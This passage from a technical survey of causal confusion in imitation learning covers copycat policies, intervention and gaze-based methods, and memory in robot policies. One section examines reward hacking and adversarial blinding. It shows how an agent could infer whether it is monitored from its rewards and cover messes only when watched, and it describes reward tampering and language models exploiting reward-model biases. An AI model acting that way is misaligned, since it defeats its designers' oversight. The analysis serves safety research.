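Features can contain a cue that the policy never uses. Elazar and Goldberg's attackers recovered race from the features, but this does not show that the sentiment classifier relied on it. Kumar and colleagues make this point about earlier evaluations, so their own score uses the classifier's answers.

Conversely, a policy can depend on the cue even though its features contain no surplus information about it, which is more serious for imitation. The argument for this is theoretical, and none of the experiments above tests it directly. If the features equal the expert's current action on every recorded step, neither a target-conditioned adversary nor a perfect kernel measure penalises them, whether or not the encoder used the cue to compute the action.

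Two encoders can produce the same output in different ways. The first outputs throttle when the light is green and braking when it is red. The second repeats the previous action unless the light has just changed, in which case it switches to the action for the new colour. If the recorded driver switches pedals exactly when the light changes, both encoders output the driver's action at every step, so they have the same imitation loss and the same penalty.

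Suppose that during a rollout, glare hides the light at the moment it turns green. One step later the glare has gone, and the first encoder outputs throttle. The second encoder detects changes by comparing the current frame with the previous one. Because the previous frame was unreadable, it detects no change and repeats the previous action, braking. From the next step on, both frames show green, so it still detects no change. The car stays at the green light, as it would with a policy that only copies the previous action.

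The penalty depends only on how features, previous actions and current actions occur together in the training data, not on what the encoder would output if the previous action had been different and the light the same. In practice, the penalty has some effect because cloned policies rarely reproduce the expert exactly, and the errors of a policy that copies reveal the previous action. This effect weakens as the network fits the recordings more closely. A network large enough to memorise every recorded action could reduce the penalty to zero on those recordings and still have leakage on new ones, so leakage should be measured on recordings the encoder has not trained on.

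An intervention would distinguish the two encoders in the example, but even a held-out measurement would not, since both are right on every recording of this kind. Lee's swap test on the drone policy replaced the record of the last command while keeping the camera image. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with synthetic sentences, adding or removing the cue and measuring how far the classifier's prediction moved. The test is harder to build for a policy that receives several camera frames, because changing only the previous action means altering the earlier frames so that the car appears to have moved differently, while the light and the other traffic stay the same.

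## How the unwanted cue is identified

Someone has to choose the variable the adversary will predict before it can be trained. In the copycat problem, the designer knows in advance that this variable is the previous action. When recordings come from several domains, it is the label that identifies each recording's source. With constraining sets, the designer doesn't have to name the cue, but someone still has to pick frames that differ only in irrelevant ways. In many other tasks, nobody has written down which parts of the scene the expert responded to, and it may not be possible to determine this from the recordings.

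### The cup and the bowl

*CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to pick up a coffee cup. In every demonstration, a bowl stands next to the cup. A policy that reaches for the cup and one that reaches for the place beside the bowl would make the same movements in all the demonstrations, but only the first would still work once the bowl is removed.

They also give a linear version. Let each row of a matrix Z hold the robot's inputs at one step, and let U hold the expert's actions. If the expert's own weights are W*, then ZW* = U. Now take any V for which ZV = 0. Then

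Z(W* + V) = ZW* + ZV = U,

so the weights W* + V fit the recordings just as well. They fail when the inputs change in such a way that ZV is no longer zero.

For example, let the cup stand c centimetres along a counter, with the bowl always at b = c − 10. The hand should go to c. Every rule of the form

u = wc + (1 − w)(b + 10)

fits perfectly, whatever the value of w. If the cup is later at 50 and the bowl at 10, the rule with w = 1 sends the hand to 50 and the rule with w = 0 sends it to 20. With positions measured from their averages, the standard formula for choosing among equally good solutions takes the one with the smallest weights. That splits the weight evenly, and the hand stops at 35, 15 centimetres short of the cup. More recordings of the same kind change nothing.

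An exact tie requires one input to be an exact linear function of the others, so Dai and colleagues go too far when they write that any correlation between the inputs produces one. If the bowl's distance from the cup varies a little, the best weights are unique but hard to estimate. With N independent demonstrations, random errors of size σ in the expert's actions and a spread of s in the bowl's distance, the standard error of the bowl's weight is about σ/(s√N). For 20 demonstrations and errors of 1 centimetre, a spread of 1 millimetre gives a standard error of 2.2, which is far too large to tell a weight of 0 from a weight of 1. Increasing the spread to 5 centimetres reduces the standard error to 0.045.

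Causal discovery algorithms are meant to infer causes from recorded data alone. De Haan and colleagues tried one standard test on imitation in MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added the previous action to the car's state as a spurious cue. The test counts a variable as a cause of the expert's action if it still gives information about that action once the previous state and action are known. Before conditioning on the previous state and action, the two true causes gave 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the spurious cue gave 0.654. After conditioning, the figures were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027 bits, respectively. By this test, none of the three is a cause, although the spurious cue comes closest.

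The test fails because the car's previous state and action fully determine its current state, which therefore adds no information beyond them. De Haan and colleagues point out that this is true of at least part of the state in most realistic tasks. Identifying the unwanted cue therefore requires information that passive recordings don't provide.

### Trying out the candidate causes

De Haan and colleagues' main example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy whose camera image includes the dashboard can learn to brake only when the light is on. If someone could switch the light on and off by hand, the driver would ignore it, which would immediately show that the light does not cause the braking. Setting a variable in this way, instead of waiting for it to change, is called an intervention.

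The method intervenes indirectly, by trying out policies that use different parts of the observation. It must first divide the observation into features x₁ to xₙ that each describe one thing, such as the position of a ball. For images, it uses a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, with a penalty that encourages the numbers to vary separately.

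They then train one policy to work with every possible subset of the features. A list G of zeros and ones marks which features the policy may use, and the policy receives both the permitted features and the list:

π_G(x) = f(x ⊙ G, G),

where ⊙ sets the features marked 0 to zero. Each training step draws G at random and applies the ordinary imitation loss. With 30 features there are about a billion subsets, but a single network covers them all.

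The last stage searches for the right subset of features. In one version, the policy runs an episode with a candidate subset G and receives only the total reward at the end. A linear regression estimates how much each feature adds to the reward, and later episodes use the promising features more often. For example, a table-tennis game might have two features, the ball and a printed number that shows the previous action. Suppose the policy scores −20 with neither feature, 15 with the ball alone, −20 with the number alone and −5 with both. The regression would give the ball a weight of +25 and the number a weight of −10, so the search would keep the ball and drop the number.

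The other version collects situations from rollouts and asks the expert what to do in those where the policies for different subsets disagree most. It then chooses the subset whose policy best matches the expert's answers. This takes few queries because the answers are used only to choose between existing policies, not to train a new one.

De Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the input in five tasks: MountainCar, the one-legged Hopper and three Atari games. On MountainCar and Hopper, tens of trial episodes brought the reward close to that of a clone never given the cue, and the search found the correct subset. GAIL needed about 1,500 episodes to do as well on Hopper. On the games, the trial episodes restored the lost reward in Pong and UpNDown and part of it in Enduro. Expert queries helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that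 agreement with the expert is an imperfect substitute for reward.

The search depends on the features being properly separated. When de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained some of the cue, the reward was −145 instead of −137 after 30 trial episodes, and −165 instead of −140 after 20 expert queries. This fits the method's poor results in Wen and colleagues' comparison, where the cue was spread over the whole past observation. The trial episodes can also be dangerous outside a simulator, because some feature subsets leave out pedestrians, and a car would have to drive using those subsets to find out that pedestrians matter.

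### Choosing how each demonstration starts

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a milder intervention that requires neither a reward nor queries to the expert. The designer randomizes the starting state of each demonstration, then lets the expert act as usual.

The method applies a statistical test to each feature of the first observation. It looks for a variable in the system's true state, such as a position or a speed, that is related both to the feature and to one of the expert's actions in the next few steps. If it finds one, the feature might be a cause, and the policy keeps it. Otherwise, the method masks the feature at every step. In the kitchen example, if the designer placed the cup and bowl independently, the bowl's position would be related to the bowl's feature but not to the expert's movements, so the method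 would mask that feature.

The test uses the first step because the state there is drawn at random, so no earlier actions have affected it. Later in a recording, almost everything shares a past cause. By step 50, for example, an indicator of the previous action is related to the state because earlier actions helped produce that state.

Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, given unlimited demonstrations, the method will not mask a feature that the expert uses. The proof assumes, among other things, that the expert follows the same rule at every step and attends only to features that reflect the true state. They do not guarantee that the method will mask every spurious feature.

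The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks with images. In CartPole, a coloured square in the corner of the screen showed the previous action. The β-VAE compressed each image to three numbers, and the method masked only the one that recorded the square's colour. In Reacher, which simulates a two-jointed arm, the position of a red dot showed the last two motor commands. On both tasks, the masked policy did much better in rollouts than ordinary cloning. It came close to a clone trained on images with the cue covered by hand, though a gap remained on Reacher, probably because the β-VAE had not separated the features cleanly.

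Both cues were added to the screen and had no role in the physics. A cue that is part of the true state is harder to identify. For example, Lee's drone policy could infer the last command from the drone's measured velocity and repeat it. If the expert also uses velocity, as a good pilot would, this method keeps velocity as an input. The test can find a feature that the expert ignores, but it can't identify the wrong use of a legitimate feature.

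### Gaze and markers

The people who give the demonstrations usually know what they are responding to. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, collect some of this knowledge with an eye tracker. For each frame, they build a map of where the person was looking, with a soft spot around each point of gaze:

gᵢ ∝ Σⱼ α^|j| N(pᵢ₊ⱼ, γ²β^(−2|j|) I).

Here pᵢ₊ⱼ is the point of gaze j frames later, or earlier if j is negative, and N is a Gaussian spot centred on it. Frames further away in time count for less and have wider spots. With α = 0.7, the value used for video games, a glance four frames away has 0.24 times the weight of the current one. Future frames are available because training happens after the recording. People often look at an object shortly before it matters.

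The training loss is

L = L_BC + λ‖φ(e) − g‖² / M,

where L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss, M is the number of pixels and φ(e) is a map of how active the encoder's last image layer is at each place. The penalty raises activity where the person looked and lowers it elsewhere. An adversary's penalty concerns information that the features should not contain, wherever it comes from. The gaze penalty concerns regions of the image, and nobody has to say what the spurious cue is.

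Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded 1,160 minutes of people playing 15 Atari games. When the previous action was printed on the screen, their policies trained with gaze data scored on average 27.1 per cent more than ordinary clones and beat them on 14 of the 15 games. On the two games where they varied the amount of gaze data, a fifth of it was enough for reasonable results. In ten CARLA driving tasks, gaze improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent in new weather and lighting, but they trained only one model per method.

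The method assumes that the cue does not attract the person's gaze, though Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that people get distracted. Their main test easily meets this assumption, because they apparently added the printed number to the images after the recording. If so, no player could have looked at it. They also state that the method is not designed for the copycat problem. When a driver watches the car ahead, the policy could use that region to judge distance or to infer whether the driver was just braking, and the driver's gaze would be the same in both cases.

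Dai and colleagues ask the teacher directly which objects matter. The teacher sticks small printed markers on those objects before a demonstration and names them aloud during it. A vision model finds the named objects, and the software blacks out the rest of each image. The encoder trains on these masked images, and part of its output is trained to match the markers' positions.

The finished robot has to work without markers or instructions, so a second encoder c then learns to produce the same features from the full image y as the first encoder f produces from the masked image y′. With x for the robot's joint positions, its loss is

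L_causal = Σ‖f(x, y′) − c(x, y)‖².

The original problem can return at this stage if the bowl always stands beside the cup in the full images, because the second encoder can learn to predict the cup's position from the bowl. When they can, Dai and colleagues add what they call play data, which are images of the objects in new arrangements, with the relevant objects marked but without any demonstration of the task. These images can break the correlation between cup and bowl with less effort than new demonstrations would take.

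In a simulated task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was on the left or right of the table in every demonstration. After training on 120 demonstrations, it almost always succeeded with the block in the middle, while none of the five comparison methods reached a 20 per cent success rate. But it had also trained on play data with the block in random places, presumably including the middle, so the markers alone may not explain the difference.

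A study by Dai and colleagues with ten users is fairer in one way, because it takes the teacher's time into account. Each user had five minutes per method to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine, and gave about 11 ordinary demonstrations or about 9 with markers and speech. The researchers then trained each method on seven minutes' worth of the pooled data. The robot succeeded in over 77 per cent of tests with the markers and speech and in about 40 per cent without them. The tests covered only nine arrangements, each with three trained policies, and eight of the ten users had worked with robots before.

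### Masking objects without naming any

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2021) presents OREO, a method that doesn't need a person to identify which object matters. The paper begins with a cue that occurs naturally in Pong, the score at the top of the screen. A clone trained on the normal screen scored 3.1 points on average, but −15.6 when the score display was hidden. A clone trained with the display hidden scored 16.6, and 15.9 when the display was visible. Someone who suspects the display can cover it, but OREO is for cases where nobody has suspected the cue.

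OREO first trains a network that assigns each small region of an image to one of 512 codes. Regions that show similar things, such as paddles or background, tend to receive the same code. While the policy trains, OREO randomly switches off each code half the time, along with every region assigned to it. Any one object is often missing, so the policy can't rely on it. Ordinary dropout hides single units, so the rest of the object usually remains visible.

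On 27 Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen, OREO averaged 105.6 per cent of the human score, compared with 73.2 per cent for ordinary cloning and 91.7 per cent for a method that hides random square blocks. The medians were closer, at 51.2 per cent for OREO, 44.1 for cloning and 49.8 for random blocks, so a few games account for much of the difference in averages. In CARLA, OREO completed 70 per cent of routes with one turn, compared with 43 per cent for cloning.

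Random masking treats the cup and the bowl alike. If each is hidden half the time and the two always move together, the best linear policy gives each a weight of one third. If the cup then moves 30 centimetres and the bowl stays put, the hand moves 10. This policy depends less on the bowl than a policy that learned to use only the bowl, but it still gives the cup no more weight than the bowl. Park and colleagues acknowledge that OREO does not identify which objects are causes.

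Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared masking with gaze on their own recordings. The table gives the average improvement in score over ordinary cloning. Gaze-guided dropout, an earlier method, uses gaze to decide which parts of the image to hide.

| Method | Normal screen | Previous action printed on screen |
|---|---|---|
| OREO | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| OREO and GABRIL | 21.9% | 29.3% |
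| Gaze-guided dropout | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| Gaze-guided dropout and GABRIL | 22.7% | 32.7% |

Random masking and gaze helped equally without an added cue, but gaze helped more than twice as much as masking when a cue was added. This is what one would expect if gaze indicates which parts of the image the policy should ignore. The comparison comes from GABRIL's designers, and no method was best on every game.

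### Hiding the source of the reward

A designer can also name a cue for safety reasons, when an agent that knew about it could misuse it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss reward hacking, where an agent finds an easy way to maximise its formal objective that defeats the designer's purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might cover the mess or switch off its camera. Among several preliminary ideas for preventing this, they suggest adversarial blinding, which uses an adversary to keep an agent from understanding how its reward is produced, making the process harder for it to exploit.

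A simple calculation shows when this could work. Suppose a robot earns 1 point when a mess looks clean, minus 0.5 for the effort of cleaning it or 0.1 for the effort of covering it with a rug. In some episodes the reward depends on a ceiling camera, which the rug fools, and in the others on a floor sensor, which it does not. A robot that can detect which device is in use covers the mess under the camera, for a net 0.9, and cleans under the sensor, for 0.5. A robot that cannot detect this has to do the same thing every time. If the camera is in use half the time, covering earns 0.4 on average and cleaning earns 0.5, so this robot cleans. If the camera is in use 80 per cent of the time, covering earns 0.7, so it covers the mess.

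Blinding requires a reward process that varies during training. If the same camera determines every reward, the uncertainty H(z) about the device z is zero, so the mutual information between z and the features is also zero and the adversary has nothing to penalise. Reinforcement learning still strengthens whatever earns reward, so the robot can learn to use the rug by trial and error, without any internal description of the camera.

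The adversary would also have to examine everything the agent remembers. Suppose one feature is a random 0 or 1, and the next step's feature repeats it if the camera is on and reverses it if the camera is off. Neither feature alone contains any information about the camera, so an adversary that receives one step at a time cannot tell whether the camera is on, while an agent with memory can tell with certainty by comparing the two features.

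As with the driver's current and previous actions, when features the task needs also predict the cue, even a perfect adversary cannot remove all information about the cue without harming the task. Suppose half the rooms have desks, and the camera is in use in 90 per cent of the rooms with desks and 10 per cent of the rooms without. If a robot detects desks to steer round them, that same information correctly predicts whether the camera is in use 90 per cent of the time.

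A capable agent could also infer whether it is being monitored from the results of its own actions. If the robot observes its rewards, and leaving a mess is penalised 90 per cent of the time in a monitored room but 10 per cent of the time in an unmonitored one, then three messes without a penalty are 9³ = 729 times as likely in an unmonitored room as in a monitored one. To prevent this inference, the designer would have to hide the rewards and everything that reveals them, both in training and in every later situation.

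*Reward tampering* is a more serious form of the problem. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) distinguishes it from reward gaming. An agent games its reward by exploiting a mistake in the reward function, and tampers with it by bypassing or changing the process that computes it. Blinding might make tampering harder to plan, but the process remains just as vulnerable to an agent that discovers tampering by chance. Better reward functions can in principle remove the opportunities for gaming, though the paper calls it an open question whether they will in practice.

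### Named cues in language models

A language model's knowledge of how its reward is produced is hard to capture in a single variable. Language models learn from large amounts of text, some of which describes how developers train and evaluate them. An adversary would need labels for every way this knowledge could appear in the features.

Specific flaws in the reward are easier to name. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) notes that language models trained on human feedback often exploit flaws in their learned reward functions, writing text that scores very highly but that people rate badly. Two obvious candidates are preferences for long answers and for answers that agree with the user. The designer would apply the adversary to the reward model, which scores the answers, rather than to the model that writes them. If the score did not depend on length, the writing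 model would gain no reward by adding words.

Length is easy to count, so the adversary would have exact labels. Agreement with the user is harder to label because someone has to judge it, and agreeing is right when the user is right. But length can be a legitimate cue too. If people comparing pairs of answers prefer the longer one 70 per cent of the time, they may like length for its own sake, or longer answers may contain more of what they asked for. The comparisons alone can't distinguish these explanations, just as the recordings couldn't distinguish the cup from the bowl.

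If people prefer the longer answer in 70 per cent of pairs, and the adversary makes the reward model's choices independent of which answer is longer, the model picks the longer answer in only half the pairs. It must then disagree with people in at least 20 per cent of pairs. This is an improvement if the whole preference for length was a bias, but it makes the model less accurate if the extra words were useful. Researchers could test how much of the preference is bias by intervening on length, padding some answers without adding content and asking people to compare them with the originals.

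A remedy can also reduce length without specifying it as the unwanted cue. Cui and colleagues did this by changing the discriminator's rewards, without using an adversary that predicted length.

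## Whether removing information is enough without new data

An adversary changes what a policy's features contain, but it adds no recordings. Some researchers object that the policy fails for lack of recordings, and that removing a cue can't make up for this. Their objection has three premises:

1. During a rollout, the policy meets histories that the demonstrations do not contain.
2. The imitation loss and the adversary's penalty are both averages over the demonstrations.
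3. Two encoders can agree on every demonstrated history and still differ on others.

If all three hold, neither the loss nor the penalty determines what the policy does on a history outside the demonstrations.

The first premise is plausible because the number of possible histories grows quickly with the length of the window. If an observation had only two possible values, a window of 2 observations would allow 4 histories and a window of 20 more than a million. Even the traffic-light recordings never show a green light and a stationary car in two consecutive frames, because the driver presses the throttle as soon as the light turns green. A clone that fails to react to the first green frame encounters exactly this history one step later. The second premise is true by construction. The two encoders in the earlier glare example illustrate the third, because they had the same loss and penalty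 but only one of them made the car drive off.

Removing information can still help when the right action depends on something the demonstrations cover. When a history is missing from the demonstrations, the policy extrapolates from what it has learned, and the penalty can influence how. The penalty favours an encoder that outputs only the colour of the light over one that outputs the previous action. At a green light, the first encoder outputs green even if the history is unfamiliar, and the action head has learned to press the throttle at green. But if the car has drifted to the kerb and no recording shows a driver steering back, no choice of features can teach the policy to do so.

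### Three regimes of distribution shift

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute that the copycat problem is a causal one. De Haan and colleagues had called the previous state and action a confounder, meaning a common cause that distorts the relation between two other variables. Spencer and colleagues reply that a policy with access to its history observes both, so neither is hidden, and cloning would recover the expert's behaviour given unlimited data covering every situation. They blame limited data, or a network that cannot represent the expert, and say that the policy's errors then feed back into its inputs. They accept that a cause the policy can't observe would do harm even with unlimited data.

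Their analysis sorts problems by whether the policy can represent the expert and by how well the expert covers the situations the policy will meet. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio of how often the policy visits a situation to how often the expert does.

| Regime | Can the policy represent the expert? | C | What is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Any value | Ordinary cloning with plenty of data |
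| "Goldilocks" | No | Finite | Existing demonstrations and a simulator |
| Hard | No | Infinite | Repeated queries to the expert |

In the Goldilocks regime, a cloned policy loses at most min(TCuε, T²ε) more than the expert over T steps, where ε is the policy's error rate on the expert's recordings and u is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause.

Suppose a policy receives the colour of the light and the car's speed, and glare makes some errors unavoidable. A policy that brakes whenever the car is stationary makes one error in the 100-step recording, so ε is 0.01. In a rollout, it spends 40 steps stationary at a green light, compared with one for the driver, so C is 40. If each wrong action counts as 1, the bound is 100 × 40 × 0.01 = 40, which equals the number of steps this policy gets wrong.

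Spencer and colleagues propose multiplying the loss at each recorded step by the same ratio, which they estimate by running the policy in a simulator. Step 61, where the light turns green, then has a weight of 40, while each red step has a weight of 1 and steps where the car is moving have a weight of 0. The average error of the braking policy rises from 0.01 to 0.40, while a policy that misreads the light at 3 steps in 100 stays at 0.03. Training now favours the policy that responds to the light, without anyone having to identify the spurious cue.

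This correction cannot give weight to a situation that never occurs in the recordings. If the policy receives the last two frames instead of the speed, a history of two green frames with a stationary car has a frequency of zero, so C is infinite. Giving a policy more history can therefore move a problem into the hard regime.

Spencer and colleagues speculate that the Goldilocks regime is common in practice, but their experiments don't test this. On most of the standard simulated tasks, cloning from 25 demonstrations came close to the expert's performance, which left little for a correction to improve. On Walker2d, for example, the cloned policy scored 5,349 and the expert 5,496. These policies received the complete state, whereas Wen and colleagues withheld velocities, so the good results don't contradict the failures in the 2020 paper.

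### Mistaking one's own actions for the expert's

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies an expert who knows something the learner can only infer. In the simplest example, one of five levers is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it. The learner does not know, but after each pull it is told, sometimes falsely, whether the lever was right.

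Suppose there are five levers. The expert pulls the correct one 90 per cent of the time and each of the others 2.5 per cent of the time, and the signal is false 20 per cent of the time. The learner starts by pulling lever A at random, and the signal is "wrong". A learner trained only on recordings treats this pull as if the expert had made it. If A is correct, the probability that the expert pulls it and gets this signal is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. If a given other lever is correct, the probability is 0.025 × 0.8 = 0.02, which adds up to 0.08 across the four other levers. The learner therefore gives A a probability of 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08) = 0.69, even though the signal is evidence against A, and further pulls of A make this error worse.

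A learner that recognises the pull as its own uses only the signal, so it gives A a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 4 × 0.8) = 0.06 and tries another lever. The first learner's error also depends on the noise. If the signal is false only 1 per cent of the time, that learner gives A a probability of 0.08 and also tries another lever. Swamy and colleagues found such abrupt changes in their simulations, where a small difference in the noise determined whether offline cloning eventually matched the expert or repeated one lever for 2,000 steps.

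Swamy and colleagues' theorems concern the average loss per step in very long episodes. For methods that practise in the environment, the error that remains late in the episode bounds this loss. For offline methods, the bound adds up errors from the beginning, and they prove that no better bound is possible in some problems. They assume that the hidden fact stays fixed for the episode, that a long enough history reveals it, and that early mistakes are recoverable.

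They conclude that interaction with the environment is "both necessary and sufficient" to prevent repeated actions, and they list the adversarial method among the offline approaches that lack strong guarantees. But their proof shows only that offline methods fail in some problems, not that interaction is always necessary, and offline cloning succeeds in some of their own simulated settings. The interaction doesn't have to include querying an expert, because the theorems also cover methods such as GAIL.

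Training against an adversary that predicts the previous action from the learner's features would partly correct the learner's mistake with the levers, because it discourages the learner from using its last pull as evidence. But the signal "wrong" is useless to a learner that has no record of which lever it pulled, so removing this information completely would prevent it from ever finding the right one.

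The practical reply to Swamy and colleagues is that interaction is often dangerous or expensive, as when a policy drives a car or treats patients. Spencer and colleagues point out that querying is also hard on the expert, who would have to supply fast, demanding commands without controlling the machine. A simulator removes the danger, but someone has to build it, and its physics may differ from the real robot's. Offline methods are therefore worth having even without a guarantee, provided they work often enough.

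### Reweighting the recordings and predicting changes

Keyframe weighting, which Wen, Lin and colleagues proposed in 2021, gives more weight to recorded steps where the expert's action changes unexpectedly. In the traffic-light recording, this is step 61. If that step counts w times and the others once, copying has an average error of w/(99 + w). When w is above about 3.1, this exceeds the 3 per cent error of the policy that misreads the light. Spencer and colleagues' correction raises the weight of the same step, but keyframe weighting finds it without a simulator, though it can't create a missing history either.

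Residual action prediction, the design by Chuang and colleagues, changes the network instead. A memory module receives the whole window of images and learns to predict the change r = aₜ − aₜ₋₁. The policy receives the current image and the module's internal features m. A barrier stops the policy's gradient from entering the module, so the imitation loss cannot put the previous action into m. The aim is for m to say as much as possible about the current action beyond what the previous one reveals:

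I(m; aₜ | aₜ₋₁) = H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m, aₜ₋₁) ≥ H(r | aₜ₋₁) − H(r | m).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so training the module to predict r raises this lower bound. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that this training is not guaranteed to remove all information about the previous action. For example, the module can keep a feature recording that the light has just turned green, which the target-conditioned adversary would penalise.

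They compared the methods in the CARLA driving simulator, with three trained policies per method. The table gives the average number of routes completed:

| Method | Training town, regular traffic | Training town, dense traffic | New weather, dense traffic | New town, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, current image | 37.6 | 13.1 | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| Cloning, seven images | 67.1 | 34.1 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
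| Adversarial method | 58.0 | 31.2 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| DAgger, 150,000 queries | 69.7 | 42.7 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| Keyframe weighting | 74.4 | 41.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
| Residual prediction | 78.1 | 52.0 | 19.0 | 25.7 |

Residual prediction also led in the two conditions not listed. It beat DAgger here even though DAgger queried the expert 150,000 times. On simulated robots with image inputs, residual prediction scored 800 on Walker2d and 914 on HalfCheetah, compared with 769 and 819 for keyframe weighting and 614 and 615 for ordinary cloning with history.

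Chuang and colleagues then tested whether the policies relied on apparent motion. They took recorded moments when the car was moving and the policy chose to keep driving, then replaced the earlier images with copies of the current one so that the car appeared to be standing still. The ordinary clone stopped in 40.9 per cent of these cases, the policy with keyframe weighting in 23.0 per cent and the one with residual prediction in 16.2 per cent. They also trained a small network to predict the previous action from each policy's features. Its error was 0.048 for the ordinary clone, 0.050 for keyframe weighting and 0.075 for residual prediction.

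Keyframe weighting thus nearly halved the false stops while leaving almost as much information about the previous action in the features, so a policy can learn to use a cue less even when its features still contain it. Chuang and colleagues did not run these two tests on the adversarial policy.

### Coverage of long histories

The coverage objection has become stronger as robots take on tasks that require memory. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained robot arms on tasks where the robot cannot tell from the current image what to do next. In one simulated task, the robot enters the code 1112134 on nine buttons whose positions change between episodes. After pressing a 1, it has to remember how many buttons it has already pressed.

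Their policies are diffusion policies, which generate actions by starting from random numbers and removing noise in steps. Each prediction is a chunk, a sequence of future actions. To find out what the features contained, Sobol Mark and colleagues trained a classifier to read off the number of buttons pressed. It did well on expert recordings with chunks of either 10 or 50 actions. On the policies' own rollouts, it became 7.2 times worse with the short chunks and 2.9 times worse with the long ones. (The paper describes these figures in one place as a fall in accuracy and in another as a rise in error.)

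Shortening the chunks also lowered the task score considerably, but it hardly affected a policy that received the true count as an input. A policy trained on chunks of 50 that carried out only the first 10 actions still did much better than one trained on chunks of 10, so the benefit comes from what the network learns to predict rather than from making fewer decisions. Suppose each button takes 100 steps to reach, and the arm's motion reveals the current target but not the next one. A chunk of 10 extends into the next movement from only 9 of the 100 starting points, while a chunk of 50 does so from 49. With the longer chunk, the count therefore helps predict the actions in many more training examples.

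Sobol Mark and colleagues next added a loss that trained the image encoder to predict the true number of buttons pressed, so that the features would contain the right information. Accuracy improved on unseen expert recordings but fell from 86 to 18 per cent on rollouts, where guessing among seven answers would give 14. The task score, the share of buttons pressed in the right order, fell from 55.5 to 19.0 per cent. The encoder had presumably learned to use cues, such as elapsed time, that matched the count reliably only in expert histories.

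Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that coverage is the bottleneck and that a better training loss cannot remove it. Their experiment shows that a correct target, scored only on demonstrations, can make a policy worse. It is weaker evidence against an adversary, which penalises a chosen cue instead of rewarding every cue that predicts the count. They tested neither an adversary nor the kernel penalty that Seo and colleagues developed to replace it.

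Their own method, Big Picture Policies, replaces most of the history with a few keyframes. These are images of important events, and differ from the reweighted steps of the 2021 method. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, checks about once a second whether a chosen event has occurred. If φ(oₜ) is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the keyframes are

K = {t : φ(oₜ) = 1 and φ(oₜ₋₁) = 0},

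so an event that lasts several seconds counts once. The policy receives the current image and the keyframes. Because the model takes 3 to 5 seconds to answer, training hides keyframes from the most recent 3 seconds.

Suppose a robot has to move two handfuls of marshmallows and can miss up to three times before each. The 16 possible combinations of misses have different histories, but all lead to the same sequence of keyframes. A policy trained on a few combinations can therefore handle the rest.

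This method also removes information, but it does so at the input, so the removal holds for every history, including those that appear only in rollouts. Adversarial training teaches the encoder to discard a cue on demonstrated histories, with no check on whether it does so on others. However, this method requires a designer to specify what the policy should remember, rather than what it should ignore, by writing a question for each task, such as whether the hand has just dropped marshmallows into the red bowl.

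On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, Sobol Mark and colleagues also tested past-token prediction, which trains a policy to predict its past actions as well as its future ones:

| Task | Keyframes | Past-token prediction | Ordinary history | Current image only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 65.0% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Swapping mugs | 60.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
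| Stacking puzzle | 56.0% | 52.0% | 21.0% | 6.5% |
| Searching drawers for keys | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.1% |
| Average | 53.6% | 31.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |

The puzzle scores include partial completion. The keyframe and past-token prediction policies each solved the whole puzzle in only 2 of 18 trials. Excluding the puzzle, the averages are 52.8 per cent for keyframes, 25.0 for past-token prediction and 10.0 for ordinary history. The policies with ordinary history sometimes repeated the movements of a demonstration regardless of the scene, such as carrying an empty hand to the bowl and opening it.

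The main comparison on the mug task used 200 of the 900 demonstrations that five operators had recorded. As Sobol Mark and colleagues added more, the policy with ordinary history first got worse and then caught up with the keyframe policy. This supports the coverage explanation, because the operators worked at different speeds and with different strategies, and so recorded a wider range of histories.

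Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, also found that long histories do less harm as data increase, but they give the network's design a larger role. With a suitable way of feeding past observations into the network, ordinary history worked on many tasks with a typical amount of data. In their tests, a diffusion transformer, the type of network that Sobol Mark and colleagues used, largely failed. On a version of the marshmallow task, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues' policy achieved a high success rate from 100 demonstrations with a window of 92 observations, whereas Sobol Mark and colleagues had used 250 demonstrations and four past images, 3 seconds apart. The robots and scenes differed too, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it casts doubt on whether coverage alone explains the poor results for ordinary history.

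### Training a policy to predict its past actions

Past-token prediction seems to contradict the adversarial method, because it trains the network to keep the information that an adversary removes. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* after measuring how predictable a policy's next action is from its last one. They divided the prediction error on expert actions by the error on the policy's actions, much as Wen and colleagues had done. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable from the previous action than the expert's are.

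Policies trained by regression, which output a single best action, had ratios above 1. Diffusion policies had the opposite fault, with successive actions too loosely connected and ratios between a tenth and a hundredth of the expert's.

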